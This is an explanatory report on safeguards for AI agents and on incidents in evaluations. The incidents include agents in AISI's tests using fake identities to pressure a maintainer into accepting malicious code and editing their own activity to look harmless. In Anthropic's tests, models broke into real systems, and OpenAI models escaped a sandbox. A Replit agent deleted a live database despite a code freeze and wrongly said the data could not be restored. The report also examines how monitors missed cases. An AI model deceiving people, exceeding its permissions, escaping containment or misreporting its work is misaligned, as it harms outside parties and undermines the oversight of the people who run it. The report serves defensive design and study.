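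### AISI's agents had more access than their task needed

AISI ran its challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

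That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The same access let them create accounts and send messages, which the task did not require. To follow the principle of least privilege, AISI could have stored approved tools inside the test environment or allowed connections only to particular sources. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into these challenges. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough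 as models improved.

Internet access also let agents cooperate through a public website, although AISI was assessing them independently. One agent left messages there for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. A designer who checks only the channels built into a system would miss this route.

The maintainer refused approval, so the gate that worked was the open-source project's rather than AISI's. The fake identities show a weakness in such gates. Requiring a second approval adds little protection if one participant can control both accounts, so the project needs to verify that the approvers are different people.

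AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. A monitor built for the evaluation might have stopped the agent earlier, and clearer instructions might also have helped. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

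Willison finds the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI says its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Anthropic's models used a connection that should have been closed

In Anthropic's four cases, the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the connection open. Every prompt said that the model had no internet access, and none said which systems were in scope. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

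- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. Across four runs, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It published harmful code in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran the code.
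- An internal research model concluded that it was working on a complete copy of the internet. It later realised that a system it had broken into was real, and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 case less closely than the others, but the case suggests a simple design change. An agent needs a way to report that a task is impossible or unsafe and end its work. The electronic institutions of d'Inverno and colleagues included a check for this, which required every role to have a way to leave a scene.

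Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On that view, the models had simply believed their prompts. The September assessment, based on a closer study of the same cases, also found the models at fault. It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

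To test this, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour as the evidence that it was not in a simulation became stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

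A clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done less with Mythos 5. Closing the internet connection would have protected outside organisations whatever the models believed. Anthropic also thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The company and its partner could have found the error by testing every route to the internet before the runs began.

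Monitoring could have provided a second safeguard, depending on what information the monitor received. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours in tests. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. This result supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. However, that type of classifier would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

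Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, but not well enough to make these safeguards unnecessary. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

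### OpenAI's models overcame a working barrier

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a containment failure, because the models defeated the controls around them. Bhushan calls the AISI case an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had for purposes nobody intended. Anthropic's cases are closer to AISI's. Anthropic had meant to close the connection, but the models did not have to defeat anything to use it. (The distinction concerns the barrier around the agent. In Anthropic's cases, the models did get past the outside organisations' own defences.)

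The two kinds of failure need different remedies. AISI and Anthropic could have prevented theirs by removing internet access or restricting it to what the task required. OpenAI had already tried to isolate its models, but the barrier had a flaw it did not know about. A second barrier without the same flaw might have stopped the models, and an alarm for unexpected outside connections might have shortened the incident. Bhushan writes that the models also exploited shared infrastructure, so running dangerous tests on separate equipment could have limited what they reached.

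Bhushan recommends that software check every action against a record of who delegated the task and with what authority. Such a record would help where authority grows as agents hand work to one another. But in the AISI case, the excessive access came from the people who set up the test, so a record of the permissions they set would have allowed the same connections.

### An instruction did not protect a live database

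Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and succeeded.

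The freeze was only a stated rule, and the agent's permissions still covered the live database, so it had no barrier to overcome. No attacker was involved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

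Separate databases would have let the agent do its job and make mistakes on a copy. Requiring approval for deletions would have been less reliable, since people often approve dangerous commands. Backups limited the damage, but Lemkin almost didn't use them because the agent described them wrongly. A company should therefore be able to check, without relying on the agent's account, what the agent did and what can be undone. In the invoice system, the equivalent of a separate database would be an account with no money in it for testing new versions of the payer.

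### Why incidents cannot be turned into failure rates

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but its test was not necessarily that much more dangerous, because AISI counted attempted violations, most of which failed, while Anthropic counted successful ones. AISI also deliberately gave all its agents internet access, while Anthropic reviewed every run in which it thought a model could have obtained access. Neither rate applies to a company whose agents answer customers or pay invoices, because both come from tests in which models were asked to attack something and their misuse filters were switched off.

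Incidents that nobody notices don't get recorded. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but few companies keep such records or have the means to search them. Those that do may choose not to publish what they find.

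Published incident reports also leave out the designs that worked. If most companies let their agents write to live databases, most database accidents will involve that permission, even if it is no more dangerous than the alternatives. A comparison would need to include companies that grant the permission and have no accidents, and companies that refuse it but still lose data.

A single report can still establish that an action was possible and which safeguards failed to stop it. It is harder to tell what would have happened under another design. The answer is fairly reliable when the change removes a step that the harm required, such as the connection in Anthropic's tests or access to Lemkin's live data, but much less reliable when the change works through the model's choices, as a clearer prompt does. Anthropic's replays partly solve this problem by varying the evidence while keeping the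 model and the earlier events the same. However, each replay starts from a transcript that the original design produced, so it cannot show how the run would have developed if the agent had had a narrower role or different tools from the beginning.

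## Risk analyses and official guidance

Incident reports only cover existing systems, and companies are just starting to connect their agents to those of suppliers and customers. Nobody can run a realistic experiment on millions of agents with different owners. Designers of these connected systems therefore have to rely partly on expert reasoning, which some governments have begun to commission or turn into guidance.

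Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government. The paper analyses what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact. For each failure, they trace a path from a condition that makes it more likely, through the failure, to the harm. They then look for places where someone could interrupt the path.

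One such condition in the invoice system is that the reader describes invoices to the preparer in free text. A fixed form with a field for the account number makes a misunderstanding less likely, and a delay before payment gives the company time to recover from one. Sending known bad invoices through the system tests whether both controls work. These measures all depend on a log that shows which agent did what.

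The method can cover failures that have not happened yet, but it does not estimate their probability, and Reid and colleagues say their selection of failures is not exhaustive. They consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial companies and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to each other. Much of their analysis therefore concerns systems that hardly anyone has built. In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommended testing in stages, from simulations to closely monitored pilots, because agents that are safe alone may not be safe together.

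### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the rules that any two interacting agents are certain to share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules or join a platform that sets them. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody governs all of them.

The invoice system belongs in the first tier only while it includes no outside agent. If a supplier starts using a billing agent to write its emails, the system then includes an agent the company does not control. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can misjudge their tier in this way. The company could move to the second tier by joining an invoicing platform with its suppliers. If it accepts invoices from any agent that finds its address, it is in the third tier.

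| Decision | One organisation | Shared rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The company chooses every agent and its job | The platform defines the job of a billing agent, and each supplier chooses an agent to do it | Anyone can claim to be a supplier's billing agent |
| Visibility | The company can read every prompt and log | It sees messages and the platform's records, but not the supplier's prompts or logs | It sees only the message, and may not know whether an agent or a person sent it |
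| Permitted actions | The company sets them all | It sets its own agents' permissions, and the platform's rules limit everyone | It sets only its own agents' permissions |
| Timing | The company can hold any step | Participants agree on waiting and cancellation periods | It can delay its own actions but has no agreed way to undo them |

In the second tier, the company can no longer choose or inspect every agent, and it shares decisions about actions and timing with others. In the third, it controls only its own agents. A guard that lets the payer send money only to registered accounts still works there, because the company owns both the guard and the register. Deciding whether to register a stranger's account is harder.

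Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in the third tier. A company can restrict its agents so tightly that no stranger can make them do serious harm, or it can give them broad powers and rely on shared standards to check whom they are dealing with. The invoice company takes the first approach by restricting payments to the register, but it would need the second to accept new suppliers automatically.

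### Three failures and who could prevent them

A false record can spread even when one operator runs the whole system. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file named after the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

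Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which the operator could do alone. They admit this would not have been a complete fix. They also recommend using models from different developers, which the Village already did. An agent that added a placeholder supplier to the invoice company's register could start a similar chain of errors.

Their second example involves two organisations. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could prevent this by having the agent check again just before it commits. A cooling-off period would also help, but the company cannot impose one on the seller, so either the marketplace must require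 it or the two parties must agree to it.

In a Sybil attack, one party on the open internet poses as many. A fraudster can register many agents that vouch for one another, so that it looks to another company's agent like a supplier with an excellent reputation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. One person can have many agents for innocent reasons, but a reputation system that counts each agent separately is easy to manipulate. Reid and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified principal, so that the system can ignore endorsements from agents with the same owner. No single company can arrange this for the whole internet, but it can limit how much money it risks on parties it does not know.

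Sometimes the party that could apply a control has no reason to do so. When sellers' agents keep prices high, as they did in the simulated market described earlier, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's rules to make monitoring compulsory for every seller.

### How to deal with an agent from outside

A company that cannot control an outside agent needs to know which agent it is and whom it acts for. Many people now share their passwords with agents, which makes the agents' actions look like their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should expire quickly and cover only narrow tasks, unlike a fixed access key, which works for anyone who gets hold of it.

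A developer can also change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes tying each agent's identity to claims that others can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Software would recheck these claims whenever the agent performs a critical operation.

Identity alone does not show what an agent's principal allows it to do. Tobin South and colleagues propose a framework for delegating authority to agents in a way that others can authenticate and audit. In the invoice system, delegation that the company can check might work like this:

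1. The supplier signs a credential that lets its billing agent send invoices of up to $20,000 until Friday, but not change bank details.
2. The agent presents the credential with each invoice and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
3. The company's software checks the signature and the expiry date, and whether the supplier has revoked the credential.
4. The software compares the request with the powers in the credential. It rejects a change of bank details even if the request comes from the supplier's real agent.

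These checks stop a fraudster who lacks the keys, but one who has taken over the real agent can still send false invoices within the agent's limits, so the company must also check what it is paying for. If the billing agent passes work to another agent, the second agent's credential should grant no more than the first's, as in the delegation schemes described earlier.

Part of this already works for card payments. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the financial institutions on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder.

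A platform can also set conditions of entry. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring participants to test their agents together and agree on what important terms mean. For example, one company's agent may treat a "deadline" as the day goods leave the warehouse, while another treats it as the day they arrive. A fixed message format would not reveal the difference. Where there is no platform, a company can set its own conditions, such as which strangers its agents may deal with, what proof those strangers must show and how much money can be at stake.

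When something goes wrong between organisations, each has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each participant signs the entries for its own agents and everyone can detect later changes. A signature stops the signer from later presenting a different version of an entry, but it does not prove that the entry is true.

These tools still lack an issuer that everyone trusts. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began giving them free, automated security certificates. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with the funding and standing to create one. Without a central service, it is also hard to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

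Identifying agents can affect people's privacy too. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why we want to identify agents and what this means for the people they act for. A supplier may need proof that an agent can commit its principal to a purchase, but it may not need to know who placed the order. Reid and colleagues mention one option, a credential that proves a claim, such as "sufficient funds", without revealing the details behind it.

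### What governments require and advise

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not require the company to have its finance officer oversee it.

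Under the original act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the latest version of the act.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access in advance, assign responsibility for the agents, and decide at which points a person must approve an action. Reid and colleagues cite it for several controls, including managing agents' access through the system a company already uses for its employees.

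The US work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents. It asks the public many basic questions, such as how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has summarised the comments but still has to draft a project description, according to its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (US agencies now often write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The project will at first leave out agents from untrusted sources, so it will not solve the problems of the third tier.

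The texts give different advice on roles, access and human authority:

| Text | Roles | Access | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People oversee each high-risk system | No specific limits on an agent's tools | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| Singapore's framework | Named people are responsible for agents | Limits on tools and data, set in advance | People approve actions at important points |
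| NIST | Each agent has its own identity, tied to its operator | Narrow credentials that expire quickly | Warns against relying too heavily on approvals |
| Reid and colleagues | Each agent has a named, accountable owner | Narrower permissions at each delegation | Reviewers get a limited workload and the power to stop or reverse actions |

A right to override a system is of little use to a person who doesn't notice a problem. A company could satisfy most of the wording of Article 14 with a stop button, but the studies of approvals described earlier suggest the company also needs to limit how many decisions each person reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with known bad cases to see whether they are keeping up.

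In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give voluntary advice to organisations that train or test advanced agents. After an incident, they advise organisations to keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and strengthen containment before restarting, and to notify affected parties and the government. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. A payment agent that obeyed a fraudster's hidden instruction would therefore fall outside the definition, although the company would need to take many of the same steps.

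### Evidence behind the recommendations

Some of this advice comes from experiments on AI agents, but much of it comes from experience with older systems:

| Recommendation | Main support that its authors give |
|---|---|
| Use fixed forms for messages between agents | An experiment on a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, and studies of failures in other teams |
| Add an agent that disagrees, to prevent false consensus | Experiments on how language models conform |
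| Give agents separate credentials that expire quickly | Older systems, in which stolen long-lived credentials caused major security incidents |
| Ask people for fewer approvals | Older systems, in which attackers send login requests until a tired user accepts one |
| Halt activity automatically when many agents cause a dangerous trend | Circuit breakers in stock markets |
| Tie agents to verified principals | Checks against duplicate accounts on older online services |
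| Allow a cooling-off period after a deal | Judgement |

A recommendation supported by an experiment may not work with every model. In tests by Li and colleagues, an agent that always disagreed helped groups running on one model but harmed groups running on another.

Analogies are most convincing when the difference between people and AI agents hardly matters. A thief can use a stolen access key whether a person or an agent lost it, so decades of experience with such thefts are relevant to agents. The analogy with stock markets is weaker because an exchange can stop all trading in a share, but nobody can stop all the agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that an operator who tried might lack legal protection. They also warn that some methods of managing employees do not work on agents, because the threat of dismissal cannot deter an agent.

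The advice for the third tier is the most speculative. Reid and colleagues say nobody has yet observed agents reshaping or taking over shared infrastructure on a large scale, and they present this part of their analysis as a description of what could happen, not a forecast.

### Why technical controls are not enough

Some critics think work on identity and permissions misses the main problem. In comments on NIST's post, one reader objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another noted that an agent may switch tools, delegate work and find a new route to its goal. Every identity and permission along the way can be valid even though the agent is no longer doing what its principal intended, as when a purchasing agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong servers.

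Other problems are legal or political. An AI agent cannot be held accountable for its actions, so Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent. But some harms result from many reasonable actions by different agents, and investigators could not identify a single culprit even with a perfect log. Somebody has to decide who pays for such harms, because software cannot. Voluntary standards also cannot bind people who refuse to adopt them, such as a fraudster who runs an agent on a private computer.

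A broader objection is that a society can lose control gradually even if each system works as designed. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that people might hand over one decision after another to agents, each time for a good reason, until they have little influence left. A company's risk assessment would probably miss this because it covers one system at a time and gives little weight to non-financial losses.

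Legal rules also depend on technical controls. A court cannot easily hold a supplier responsible for an agent that nobody can connect to it, and a right to cancel a payment does little good if the money has already been transferred elsewhere. The law can also give companies a reason to build better controls. For example, a platform that must cover part of the loss from a forged $12,000 invoice has much more reason to verify the sender than one that can leave the whole loss to the paying company.
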